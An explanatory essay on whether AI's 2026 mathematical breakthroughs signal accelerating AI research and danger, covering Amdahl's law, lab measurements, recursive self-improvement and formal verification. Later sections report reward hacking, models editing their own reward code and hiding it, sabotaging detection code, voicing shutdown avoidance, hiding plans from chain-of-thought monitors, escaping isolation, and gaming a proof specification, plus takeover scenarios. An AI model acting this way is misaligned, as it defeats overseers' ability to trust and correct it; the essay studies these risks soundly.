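Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and 30 of them go on reasoning that a program can check. If a model does that part 100 times faster, it takes 0.3 days and the project takes 70.3. The whole project is only about 1.4 times faster. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. It is the drug-trial formula turned upside down, with the same *f* and *s*:

overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + f/s)

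| Share of time that speeds up | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 30% | 1.37 | 1.42 | 1.43 |
| 50% | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| 70% | 2.70 | 3.26 | 3.33 |
| 90% | 5.26 | 9.17 | 10.00 |
| 99% | 9.17 | 50.25 | 100.00 |

If mathematical reasoning makes up 30 percent of the work, a model that does it ten times faster saves almost as much time as an infinitely fast one. This is a serious problem for recursive self-improvement through mathematics alone. If the first improved model cuts the project to 70.3 days and helps to build a successor that reasons another 100 times faster, the successor cuts it only to 70.003 days, a gain of less than half a percent. The process can continue only if each new model also speeds up other parts of the work.

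How much mathematical ability speeds up AI research depends partly on how long researchers wait for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90 percent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10 percent to the final training of its products. A faster reasoner does not make those experiments run faster unless it improves the code or finds a test that needs less computing power.

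How much mathematical ability speeds up AI research also depends on how much of the work people insist on checking themselves. Claude now writes code faster than people at Anthropic can review it, which the company calls a textbook case of Amdahl's law, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. If people trusted automatic checks enough to stop reviewing most code, AI could speed up a larger share of the work without any improvement in its reasoning.

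The formula assumes that researchers keep doing the project in the same way, which may be too pessimistic. Suppose that 50 of the 70 remaining days are spent on experiments, and that better mathematics lets researchers predict half of the results without running them. The project would then take 45.3 days, 2.2 times faster than at the start. A mathematical theory of why training works might make this possible, but no existing theory lets researchers skip half their experiments.

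### What the laboratories report

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude does, described in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The scale runs from AL0, where people work without AI, to AL5, where AI works alone. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "led" 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Leading, or AL4, means Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude collaborated on or led more than 90 percent of the work but did not reach AL5 in any area.

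These figures describe who does the work, and Claude could lead a task without finishing it any sooner. Suppose the percentages are shares of working time. If Claude did its 26 percent 100 times faster and nothing else changed, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. If it only doubled the speed of the roughly 64 percent on which it collaborates, research would go about 1.47 times as fast. Modest help with most tasks can therefore speed up research more than almost fully automating a quarter of them.

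Anthropic based its ratings on internal documents and Slack messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that there is no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to judge AI's work is risky.

OpenAI said the same month that it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person in the research organisation worked. But over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning accounted for a tiny fraction of what the agents wrote.

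The company also found that each researcher was running more experiments than ever, but its supply of computing power had grown too, so the agents may not account for the whole increase. It expects overall progress to lag behind such measures because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more and more of researchers' time. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was worried enough by the trend to call for a slowdown, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*.

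Google's own assessment was more cautious. FutureSearch reports that the company's document on Gemini 4 Argon, its newest leading model in September, lists its thresholds for automating and accelerating AI research as not reached. According to The Random Archivist's *2027*, a personal newsletter, OpenAI rated a newer Astra model "High" in AI self-improvement in November, but no stronger source confirms this.

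#### Evidence from outside

Outsiders can check some of OpenAI's work because the code of its programming agent, Codex, is public. Epoch AI asked language models to estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would have needed for each accepted change (*The Epoch Brief*, 2026). By these estimates, 8 percent of contributors' working days in the second quarter of 2026 contained more than 24 hours' worth of work, up from 2 percent a year earlier. If the estimates are right, the engineers must have had help on those days. But building a software product like Codex isn't the same as discovering how to train a better model.

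METR has produced the strongest evidence of a real acceleration. It spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic, with access to confidential research and results from unreleased models. According to Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare*, METR found that the abilities of Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. METR is confident that a faster increase in training computation did not cause this. It attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI but stresses that this figure is uncertain.

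If AI is responsible for 80 percent of the extra speed, it alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. By Amdahl's law, current models would then have to speed up at least 40 percent of AI research, even if they did that part instantly. That is well above the 30 percent in the first example. The inference is rough, because capabilities may not improve in proportion to the speed of research. METR also cautions that AI cannot yet make major contributions to the essential stages of training entirely on its own.

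In October, David Owen and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI asked whether AI could automate AI research yet and answered, "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise." METR's finding is compatible with this, because a model can nearly double the pace of a company's research while people still choose the questions.

### Agents and unpublished research questions

Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents on whole research projects. They gave the agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers: how to control the personas that language models adopt, and how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data unlike its training data. The agents could not look up the answers. The papers' authors, who had spent months on the same questions, graded the results.

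Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 worth of model use, additional computing power for experiments and internet access. It had to produce a paper good enough for a leading AI conference. The authors gave the two papers scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Before the test, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not fix. The agents even started with hypotheses similar to the researchers' own, but they abandoned the most ambitious ones after small, weak experiments. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

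In the second project, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. Lean would reject such a step in a proof, but nothing stopped the agent from basing a paper on it. A model that can prove theorems presumably knows that six failures do not establish a general rule, so the mistake is an example of mathematical skill not carrying over to judging evidence.

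A separate copy of the model reviewed the agents' drafts in about 15 rounds and never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, but mixed them with minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they needed to design better experiments. Both agents finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

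Kirgis and colleagues suggest that if a model can recognise bad research more reliably than it can produce good research, developers might improve models by using its reviews as rewards in training. But both papers in the test were bad, and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done equally well, so the test doesn't show whether the model would have recognised a good paper.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew they were reading a machine's work. They may also have preferred their own approaches. Repeating one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results, so the failures were not unique to Claude, but both companies have since released stronger models. Some evidence also suggests that models are getting better at research judgement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, as summarised by Cunningham and colleagues, compared the research decisions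 of the company's models with those of its staff. Claude Mythos Preview did better than the staff 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for models from 2025. However, choosing between possible next steps is easier than running a project for six days.

It is also unclear how much this weakness matters to a company. Kirgis and colleagues do not know how much progress in AI depends on open-ended research and how much on improving well-defined measures. If it depends mostly on the latter, an agent that would never get a paper accepted could still speed up progress a great deal. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, also expects major changes even if only engineering improves, though he accepts in replies to readers of his newsletter, Import AI, that evidence of big new insights from AI is thin. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), the newsletter's main piece on the subject, he argues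 that AI already writes most of the code at leading laboratories. Cunningham and colleagues report that he saw a 60 percent chance of an AI able to build its own successor by the end of 2028.

### When acceleration sustains itself

AI can speed up AI research without starting an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether progress would keep accelerating even if companies added no more people or computing power. They focus on algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need only half as much computation to train an equally good model.

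Suppose efficiency stands at 100 and researchers add 10 a month, so it grows by 10 percent a month. When it reaches 200, they must add more than 20 a month for the growth rate to rise. If better models help them add 25, growth rises to 12.5 percent. If they add only 15 because the easy improvements are gone, growth falls to 7.5 percent. AI helps in both cases, but the acceleration is self-sustaining only in the first.

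In the paper's model, this happens when the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

(return to research) × (effect of capabilities on research) × (effect of efficiency on capabilities) > 1

Cunningham and colleagues put the first number at about 1, because research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. They put the third at 6.5, using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. The second must then be greater than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional ECI point must make research about 15 percent more productive.

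One estimate of how close companies are to this uses a survey in which Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. The company's models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). At 15 percent per point, the engineers would have become more than nine times as productive.

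The true gain per point is probably lower than 9 percent, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and engineers' work is only part of research. In a METR survey, technical workers reported becoming 1.4 to 2 times as productive, which works out to 2 to 4 percent per point over the same 16 points. But Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising as models take on harder tasks.

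The threshold of 15 percent is itself very uncertain, because it depends on how fast algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates ranging from 1.5 to 10 times a year. Putting them into the formula, and leaving everything else unchanged, gives:

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Productivity gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 42% |
| 2.5 times | 18% |
| 3 times | 15% |
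| 10 times | 7% |

The acceleration would already be self-sustaining if one combined the last estimate with the engineers' own figure of 9 percent, but not if one combined any of the estimates with METR's survey. It is therefore plausible, but far from certain, that AI has not reached the threshold. METR's later finding about Anthropic does not settle the question. Models improved faster over about a year, but the company could also add staff and computing power for experiments during that time, and the threshold concerns what would happen without such additions.

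#### Acceleration in checkable work

Cunningham and colleagues also consider a "narrow" acceleration. AI might get rapidly better at improving algorithms, and at other tasks whose results are easy to check, such as mathematics and programming, without improving nearly as fast at most of the work that people pay for. In that case, a series of famous proofs and a speed-up in AI research could have the same cause, and neither would imply general capability. They suggest that this is more likely in the near term than an acceleration across all tasks.

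A narrow acceleration could also stop early. Suppose training a model has two equally expensive parts, and AI can improve the algorithms for only one of them. Even if AI makes that part free, the total cost only halves. Some algorithms also have limits. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Progress would come in spurts, and each would end unless AI learned to improve whatever was now limiting progress.

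*An apple picking model for AI R&D* compares AI's discoveries to picking the fruit on the lowest branches. When Andrej Karpathy let agents improve the training code of a small model, the changes that worked were mostly adjustments to existing settings, and he found the agents "cagey" about open-ended ideas. The article quotes Terence Tao as saying that AI was good at working through many mathematical problems and solving the easiest. He said this when AI had helped with about 50 of Erdős's problems, well before the autumn results. Those results suggest that agents could soon solve much harder problems in mathematics, and the same may be true in AI research.

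#### Dividing the work among many agents

OpenAI's agents found the Navier–Stokes proof quickly, in part because they could explore many approaches at once. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August. If AI research can be divided among agents as well as the search for that proof was, companies could speed it up just by running more agents.

Philip Trammell, Epoch AI's head of economics, thinks that most models of explosive growth rely too heavily on the assumption that doubling the number of virtual researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. But someone has to divide the work, coordinate it and combine the results. The July *Epoch Brief* summarises his conclusion that these constraints could delay runaway growth or even prevent it.

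The need to run experiments also limits AI research, much more than it limits the search for a proof. If researchers need the result of one experiment to design the next, ten week-long experiments take ten weeks, however many agents are available. Experiments that can run in parallel each need their own chips. Agents can reduce both problems by choosing better experiments, but that takes the kind of judgement Kirgis and colleagues found lacking.

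### Do improved systems get better at improving?

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) requires each improved system to be better than the last at producing the next gain. In July OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9 percent on what it calls its RSI Index, up from 41.7 percent for GPT-5.5. The tasks include fixing research systems, running experiments and helping to improve other models. But Huxiu's *递归自我改进（RSI）科普综述* (2026) points out that OpenAI has not published the full tasks or how it combines the scores, and that the index measures a model's ability to take part in AI research, not whether each improvement makes the next one easier.

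The article describes a closer test, a system called AIDE² that ran unsupervised for eight days and produced seven successively better versions of itself. The later versions also did better on tasks they had not seen before, but nobody showed that they were better at designing further versions. Wen (2026) surveyed the research in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* and found some systems that had improved how they make improvements, though only in limited settings. None of the studies established self-improvement that reliably accelerates. The survey is a preprint and has not been peer-reviewed.

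In a November experiment, researchers at the University of Illinois and five other universities let a model with 27 billion weights change those weights directly, without any training. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports that the best change raised the model's accuracy on 490 new mathematics problems from 57.2 to 63.8 percent. In a set of eight sessions, the model submitted three changes and withdrew the other five. Nobody has yet replicated the result, and the researchers tested only one family of models. They also restored the original weights before every session, so the model could not use one improvement to find the next.

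## The dangers inferred from a jump in mathematical ability

A theorem about prime numbers is harmless in itself, so people who took the Riemann proof as evidence of danger were thinking about what else the model or its successors might be able to do. Some regard the proof as a warning. Others point out that it came years earlier than forecasters expected, that training on checkable rewards may teach models to cheat, or that people can no longer follow how models reach their results.

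### The Riemann hypothesis as a warning sign

Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument has attracted the most attention. In the post that Mowshowitz quotes, he reasons that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including making better AI. He concludes that the methods might lead to "an extinction-level threat, within the unpredictably immediate future".

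He compares the proof to a private company announcing that it has produced a million tons of uranium enriched to 15 percent. The isotope that sustains a chain reaction makes up about 0.7 percent of natural uranium and about 90 percent of weapons-grade uranium. Enriching uranium to 15 percent takes most of the work needed to reach 90 percent. He does not claim that today's models are deadly.

The comparison with uranium enrichment assumes that AI research will keep working as it advances, which critics dispute. A centrifuge does the same thing to uranium at 15 percent enrichment as at 1 percent, so engineers know the process will keep working. Nobody knows this about AI research, because programs can test only part of it. Agents are good at making code faster, but the two papers they wrote on open research questions were clearly rejected.

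A defender of the argument could reply that, even if no program can judge the ideas behind a new model, a company can give the model thousands of problems and see whether it beats the old one. But each test requires training a new model, which takes far longer than checking a short proof in Lean. Models became good at mathematics by practising on millions of problems, and no company can build and test millions of models. The weakest step in the inference is therefore from being able to test new models to being able to test them often enough to train on the results.

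#### Who named it in advance

Yudkowsky wrote that over three decades the hypothesis "had been named, in advance" as the obvious warning sign, but he did not say who had named it. This matters because, as he points out, AI might have been solving whichever famous problems turned out to be easy for it. Suppose AI has an independent 3 percent chance of solving each of 100 famous problems in a given year. The chance that it solves at least one is 95 percent, so a headline about some famous problem is almost certain and we learn little from it. The chance that it solves one particular problem named in advance is still only 3 percent.

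In the older texts that link the Riemann hypothesis with dangerous AI, the hypothesis is the problem the AI is working on when it does harm. Any hard calculation would serve as well, and none of these texts treats a proof as a sign that danger is near. According to the Wikipedia article *Instrumental convergence*, Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, suggested that an AI designed to solve the hypothesis might take over all of Earth's resources to build supercomputers. The Alignment Forum's entry *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* says that the idea "possibly originates" with him. Yudkowsky used the same name for the scenario in *Creating Friendly AI* (2001).

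*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, comes closer to inferring danger from a jump in mathematical ability. In SuperSummary's retelling, its extinction scenario begins when a company called Galvanic finishes training a model named Sable. Galvanic runs Sable on 200,000 chips for 16 hours to solve hard mathematical problems, including the Riemann hypothesis. Again, though, the mathematical problem is only the setting for the scenario.

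Others may have called the hypothesis a canary in conversation or in forum posts, but these texts don't support Yudkowsky's account of its history. His point about selection can still hold without that history, since almost everyone regarded the hypothesis as the most famous open problem, and nobody could accuse him of choosing an obscure one afterwards. But a problem's fame doesn't make solving it a warning of danger. Miners carried canaries because the gas that kills people kills small birds sooner. For a proof to give a similar warning, the ability to find it would have to arrive shortly before dangerous abilities and for a related reason, which the argument about testable work is meant to establish.

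### What Bostrom's example was meant to show

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the scenario widely known in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. As Understanding AI describes it, someone asks an AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and it turns the solar system into "computronium", matter arranged to compute as much as possible. *Superintelligence 12*, Katja Grace's notes for a reading group on the book, lists the example under "infrastructure profusion", Bostrom's term for cases where an AI pursuing some goal diverts most resources to infrastructure, at people's expense.

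The danger in this example comes more from the AI's goals than from its mathematical ability. Suppose the AI has a 99.9 percent chance of finding a proof with existing computers, and a 99.9999 percent chance if it converts the whole solar system into computers. If it values only the proof, converting everything raises its chance of success by about a tenth of a percentage point and loses nothing it cares about. If it valued people's survival even a hundredth as much as the proof, the loss would be about ten times the gain, so it would leave them alone.

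Setting a modest goal does not obviously solve the problem. Grace's notes describe an AI that wants exactly ten paperclips. Once it seems to have made them, it can always use more resources to become slightly more certain that there are ten.

Claude has now helped to prove the hypothesis without causing the catastrophe Bostrom described. This neither refutes nor confirms his fears, because he was describing an AI with the power to rebuild planets and never argued that an AI able to prove the hypothesis would have that power.

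Yudkowsky argued in 2001 that an AI looking for the proof because a person asked for it would defeat its own purpose by killing that person, a mistake he compared to putting on shoes before socks. He saw two ways it could still happen. The AI might not think far enough ahead, or its programmers might make the proof its ultimate aim, so that it had no reason to care whether anyone was left to read it.

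At the time he was fairly relaxed about both. He thought a simple rule could make the AI think harder about any plan that affected a large mass of matter. He also thought an AI able to convert the solar system would be clever enough to see the mistake, and that smaller errors in the laboratory would alert programmers first. Only "sheer gibbering stupidity", in his view, would lead programmers to make the proof the AI's sole aim. But developers of language models don't write down a model's aims. They reward results, and whatever aims the model has come from its training. The scenario therefore depends on whether rewarding correct answers produces a model that aims to help the person who asked or one that aims to get the reward.

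### What the missed forecasts imply

The argument from surprise does not depend on any theory of AI's goals. Forecasters expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2035 or later, and it arrived in 2026. If dangerous abilities also arrive that much earlier than forecast, governments and companies have less time to prepare than they think. For example, a government that expected an ability in 2035 might plan to have rules ready by 2033. If the ability arrived in 2026, the rules would be seven years late.

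People close to the work had little warning either. On 10 August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) called proving the hypothesis an "unreasonable challenge" and reported that Claude had failed at it. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said the problem was no closer to being solved than a week before. That same month, Noam Brown of OpenAI said the company had tried other major problems "without success . . . (yet)", according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math*. That changed for Navier–Stokes about a month later.

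OpenAI's weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, announced on 6 October, could have served as a warning. Jonathan Keating, an Oxford mathematician, had not expected to see even that in his lifetime. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, he calls the full proof "several orders of magnitude more shocking". Claude did not expect a proof either. Mowshowitz reports that when someone asked it for the chance of one within a 40-day window, it answered 0.05 percent and called anything above 0.5 percent "badly miscalibrated". *Are Mathematicians in Jeopardy* (2011) came closer, by coincidence, with an invented news item dated 22 February 2026 in which an IBM machine claims to have solved the problem, though the post offered this as a scenario, not a forecast.

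The argument is weakest where it moves from one kind of forecast to another. People are discussing the Riemann forecasts because they failed so badly, and AI forecasts as a whole might look quite different on average. Progress has also been uneven. METR found no clear acceleration in optimisation, and Defector mentions an OpenAI researcher who used 400 million tokens without producing a realistic quantum theory of gravity.

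Forecasters can also overcorrect. Within a week of the proof, the chance implied by a real-money prediction market that someone would resolve P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5 percent to over 50 percent. Moving the odds from 1:19 to at least 1:1 is justified only if the week's news was at least 19 times as likely if a resolution is coming by then as if it isn't. Mowshowitz calls the jump an overreaction, although he thinks 5 percent was too low.

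The failed forecasts are better evidence that nobody can time these advances than that dangerous abilities are close. But uncertainty about timing is a reason to prepare early when being late would do far more harm than being early, and a government can revise rules it writes too soon.

### What models learn from checkable rewards

Reward hacking occurs when a model earns a reward without doing what its developers wanted. Suppose they ask the model for a program that sorts lists, and reward any program that passes a test on the list 3, 1, 2. The model can write a program that sorts every list, or one that prints "1, 2, 3" whatever the input. Both programs pass the test, and training makes the model more likely to write whatever passes.

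GRPO reinforces cheating most on hard problems, because it gives a rare success much more weight than a common one. If the model cannot solve a problem honestly and one of its eight attempts succeeds by cheating, GRPO gives that attempt the largest possible weight.

Models that learn to cheat on tests may go on to do worse things, and several experiments have examined whether they do. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) trained a model on a series of tasks that it could game, from flattering a user's political views to falsely marking items on a checklist as done. They then gave it a new task in which it could edit the code that calculated its own reward. It did so in 45 of 32,768 trials, about 0.14 percent, and in seven of those it also altered tests in a way that would hide the edit. A comparison model without this training never edited its reward code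 in 100,000 trials. The rate is low, but the experiment shows that mild forms of gaming can lead to serious ones.

*School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor, Chua and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on about 1,000 examples of harmless cheating, such as gaming a simple rule for grading poems. The model also began to talk about ruling the world and to try to avoid being shut down. Because it learned by imitating examples, this does not show that it would have picked up the same habits if it had been trained with rewards.

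*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic that came closer to real training. The researchers told a model about some possible hacks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on programming tasks from the company's own collection that they knew were vulnerable to hacking. Once the model had learned to hack, it also behaved worse in ways that nobody had rewarded. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code in 12 percent of trials. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in conversation but not in all its work as an agent.

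The researchers largely eliminated the wider misbehaviour by making a small change to the training instructions, which now said that hacking was acceptable in this setting. The model still hacked. A plausible explanation is that training a model to do what it believes is forbidden makes it more like a character who does forbidden things, while training it to do the same thing with permission does not. Developers can therefore reduce the danger, provided they know which kinds of cheating their training might reward.

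TechRadar's *Microsoft’s AI boss warns we’re ‘crossing a threshold’* reports that in July 2026, during a security evaluation, experimental OpenAI models got past restrictions meant to isolate them and entered another company's systems without authorisation. The incident shows that such failures also happen outside experiments on reward hacking, but not that checkable rewards caused this one.

Formal mathematics is probably one of the safer subjects to train a model on, because the proof checker Lean is much harder to exploit than a few test cases, provided that the theorem is stated correctly. Training on final answers is riskier. The argument from reward hacking therefore applies more to programming than to proofs. But companies train the same models on both, so a habit learned from weak code tests would persist in mathematics and other work.

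### Reasoning that people cannot follow

People usually supervise work by looking at the result and asking how the worker reached it. The Riemann proof made both difficult. Alpöge wrote that he was presenting a complete argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". In Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026), Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said he did not yet understand the proof, but that the computer was "way pickier than I am". The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* quotes Terence Tao as saying that mathematicians had learned "almost nothing mathematically" from it, and compares them to someone who trusts a calculator without knowing how addition works.

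Relying on Lean is reasonable for a theorem. The danger is that people may get used to accepting work they don't understand and do the same where nothing like Lean exists to check it. For example, a company might let agents reorganise its computer network and run tests to confirm that every service still works. The tests would not reveal that an agent had also given itself access to the payroll.

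Yet Fields medallists have already begun to understand the proof. Defector reports that it soon shrank from 17 million lines to 300,000, and with extreme compression to 76,000, less than half a percent of the original. This suggests that some of the difficulty came from untidy writing, not from ideas beyond human reach. But understanding the proof took the attention of leading experts, which few pieces of AI work will ever get. A proof also stays the same while people study it, whereas an agent working in a company's network continues to act.

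#### Reading the chain of thought

Supervisors can also read a model's chain of thought. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI used GPT-4o to detect reward hacking by a more capable model. GPT-4o caught 95 percent of the hacks when it could read the chain of thought, and 60 percent when it could see only the model's actions and answers. The chain of thought often contained an explicit plan to cheat.

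The researchers then penalised the model for chains of thought that revealed such plans. Under strong pressure of this kind, the model learned to hide its plans and kept hacking. A developer who trains a model's reasoning to look harmless may therefore lose the ability to detect misbehaviour by reading it.

The difference between catching 95 and 60 percent of misbehaving agents matters when a company runs thousands of agents. Suppose that ten of 10,000 agents misbehave, and the monitor wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. It will raise about 100 false alarms whether or not it can read the chain of thought. It will usually miss at most one misbehaving agent with the chain of thought, and about four without it. The people who investigate the alarms will also need the chains of thought to tell which agents misbehaved.

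Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* why monitoring a model's written reasoning works. When a task is too hard for a model to do without writing out intermediate steps, a monitor can read those steps. Better mathematical ability could weaken this safeguard. Early models had to write out each sum in a word problem about apples, whereas a stronger model can answer at once. As models improve, they may be able to plan more complicated misbehaviour without writing anything down.

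OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought had become harder to monitor. That is a concern for oversight, but it does not mean Astra was hiding anything. A chain can become less informative because the model needs fewer written steps, because it uses abbreviations readers don't know, or because training has discouraged certain statements. Only the last resembles concealment, and a developer can avoid it by not rewarding or punishing the chain's content.

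The fictional model Sable, which reasons in lists of numbers that people cannot read, shows where this could lead. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes the book's estimate that Sable's 16 hours of thought contained over a trillion such lists. If each list were one word, a person would need 14,000 years to think them all. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents produced roughly an eighth as many tokens. Their output was text, so people can read any part of it, but only another machine could read all of it in time to intervene.

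### Whether theorem provers need goals or power

A system can prove theorems without wanting to change the world or being able to. Grace's notes quote the psychologist Steven Pinker as saying that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". In his view, people who expect intelligent machines to seize power are projecting human ambition onto them, though evolution gave some people that ambition and problem-solving doesn't require it.

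AlphaProof fits this description well. It can only propose steps in Lean, so even a perfect version could not send an email or move money. If all mathematical AI worked like this, progress in mathematics would be little cause for alarm.

The systems behind the 2026 results are more general. Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis and also writes most of Anthropic's code, searches DNA databases and operates software tools. Pinker's point holds for proving theorems, but people build and sell the same models for tasks that involve action.

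These models can cause harm without having human-like desires. A model that works towards an assigned result for days, trying new approaches when old ones fail, behaves as if it had a goal for as long as the task lasts. A long proof requires this persistence, but it becomes dangerous when a safeguard stands in the way and the model treats it like any other obstacle.

Bostrom's assumption that an AI would search endlessly for resources is much stronger, and current models show little sign of doing so. In August Claude failed to prove the hypothesis and finished with a partial result. This is only weak reassurance, because people controlled how much computing power it had, and it may have had no way to get more.

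*Understanding AI* raises the possibility that a model able to solve the hardest mathematical problems would still struggle to plan a wedding or produce a podcast. Such a model would be unlikely to take over the world, which would require dealing with people and unexpected events over a long time. But it could still cause serious damage if it were good at tasks whose results are easy to check, because these include attacking software. Programs can quickly test whether an attack works, and METR's records show that discoveries of software flaws have accelerated more than anything else it measured.

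How dangerous a model is depends on which tools it can use, who gives it instructions and how it responds to limits placed on it. Proving a theorem provides almost no evidence about any of them. It does show that the model can pursue a difficult aim through a very long chain of reasoning, which makes those factors matter more.

### What the laboratories said and did about pace

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for a slowdown in September because of how quickly AI was speeding up the company's research. After the Riemann proof, Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, warned that the industry was crossing a threshold and described safety and alignment as "the only thing that matters". TechRadar points out that Microsoft is meanwhile investing in making AI more capable and more widely used.

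Microsoft had already published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct in September, which commits its models to accepting human intervention and shutdown. The company has also indicated that it would give up some capabilities for safety. These commitments cover how a model behaves but do not limit how fast the company may build the next one. They are also hard to verify because, as TechRadar notes, no mathematical proof can guarantee that a resourceful system will respect every restriction.

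Anthropic did not respond when Associated Press asked about the proof, and Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that the company declined to comment. Alpöge had messaged the chief executive, Dario Amodei, to ask whether he could announce the result, because the company was about to go public. He announced it the day after the share sale, which Associated Press calls the most valuable in history. The company now has shareholders who expect it to grow, and a slowdown would cost them money.

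The version of Claude that worked on the proof was not available to the public. Holding back a model keeps outsiders from misusing it and gives the company time to test it. But it does not slow research inside the company, where staff can use the model to help build its successor.

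## Whether the same ability can make AI safer

A model that finds flaws in software helps attackers as much as defenders, but one that writes proofs may help defenders more, because a proof that a program lacks a certain kind of flaw is of little use to anyone trying to break in. Some researchers also want to prove that an AI system will do no harm.

### Proving that a program works

Formal verification means proving that a program meets a specification, which states in a formal language what the program must do. The proof has to cover every possible input, and a tool such as Lean checks it.

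*Djinnlang* (2026) notes that sorting a list of numbers is the standard example. One simple program takes the numbers one at a time and inserts each in front of the first larger number in a new list, or at the end if there is none. The new list starts empty, so it starts in order. Each insertion adds exactly one number and keeps the list in order, so the result is right for a list of any length. Tests could never establish this, because even a programmer who tried all 3,628,800 orders of ten different numbers would not have tested a list of 11.

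The specification is easier to get wrong than the proof. Suppose the input is 3, 1, 3:

| Specification | Some outputs that meet it |
|---|---|
| The output is in order | an empty list; 7; 1, 3, 3 |
| It is in order and as long as the input | 0, 0, 0; 1, 3, 3 |
| It is in order and has the same numbers, ignoring repeats | 1, 3; 1, 1, 3; 1, 3, 3 |
| It is in order and has each number as often as the input does | only 1, 3, 3 |

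A program that always returns an empty list meets the specification in the top row, and Lean will accept a proof of this. Only the specification in the bottom row requires the program to sort, and even that one sets no limit on running time. A program that tried every possible order of 20 numbers, at a billion orders a second, could take 77 years.

A model has already exploited such a gap. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), which tests whether models can write programs together with proofs, describes a task that was meant to sort a list and remove duplicates. The specification required a number to be in the result exactly when it was in the input *and* appeared once in the result. An empty list meets this requirement for any input, because both conditions are false for every number. The model returned an empty list and proved that it met the specification. A stricter proof checker would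 not have helped, because the proof was valid.

### What cheap proofs change

Computer scientists have been able to verify programs for decades but have seldom done so, because the proofs took too much work. In the 1970s Tony Hoare challenged his colleagues to verify a compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions. They first succeeded in 2009, with CompCert, according to the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence to Assist Mathematical Reasoning* (2023). Much of the work is dull. Brigitte Pientka of McGill University told the Academies' workshop about a project in which some 400 of the 550 intermediate results were tedious groundwork.

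Models can now do a lot of this. Kan (2026), in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, tested Claude Opus 4.7 on a library of 318 theorems for Coq, a proof assistant similar to Lean. Claude proved all of them, while earlier language-model provers had managed barely one in eight. It also proved 72 results from Iris, a framework for reasoning about programs, that people had not yet carried over to Lean. Claude may have seen human proofs of many of these theorems in training, so the experiment is better evidence that models can take over routine work than that they can verify something new.

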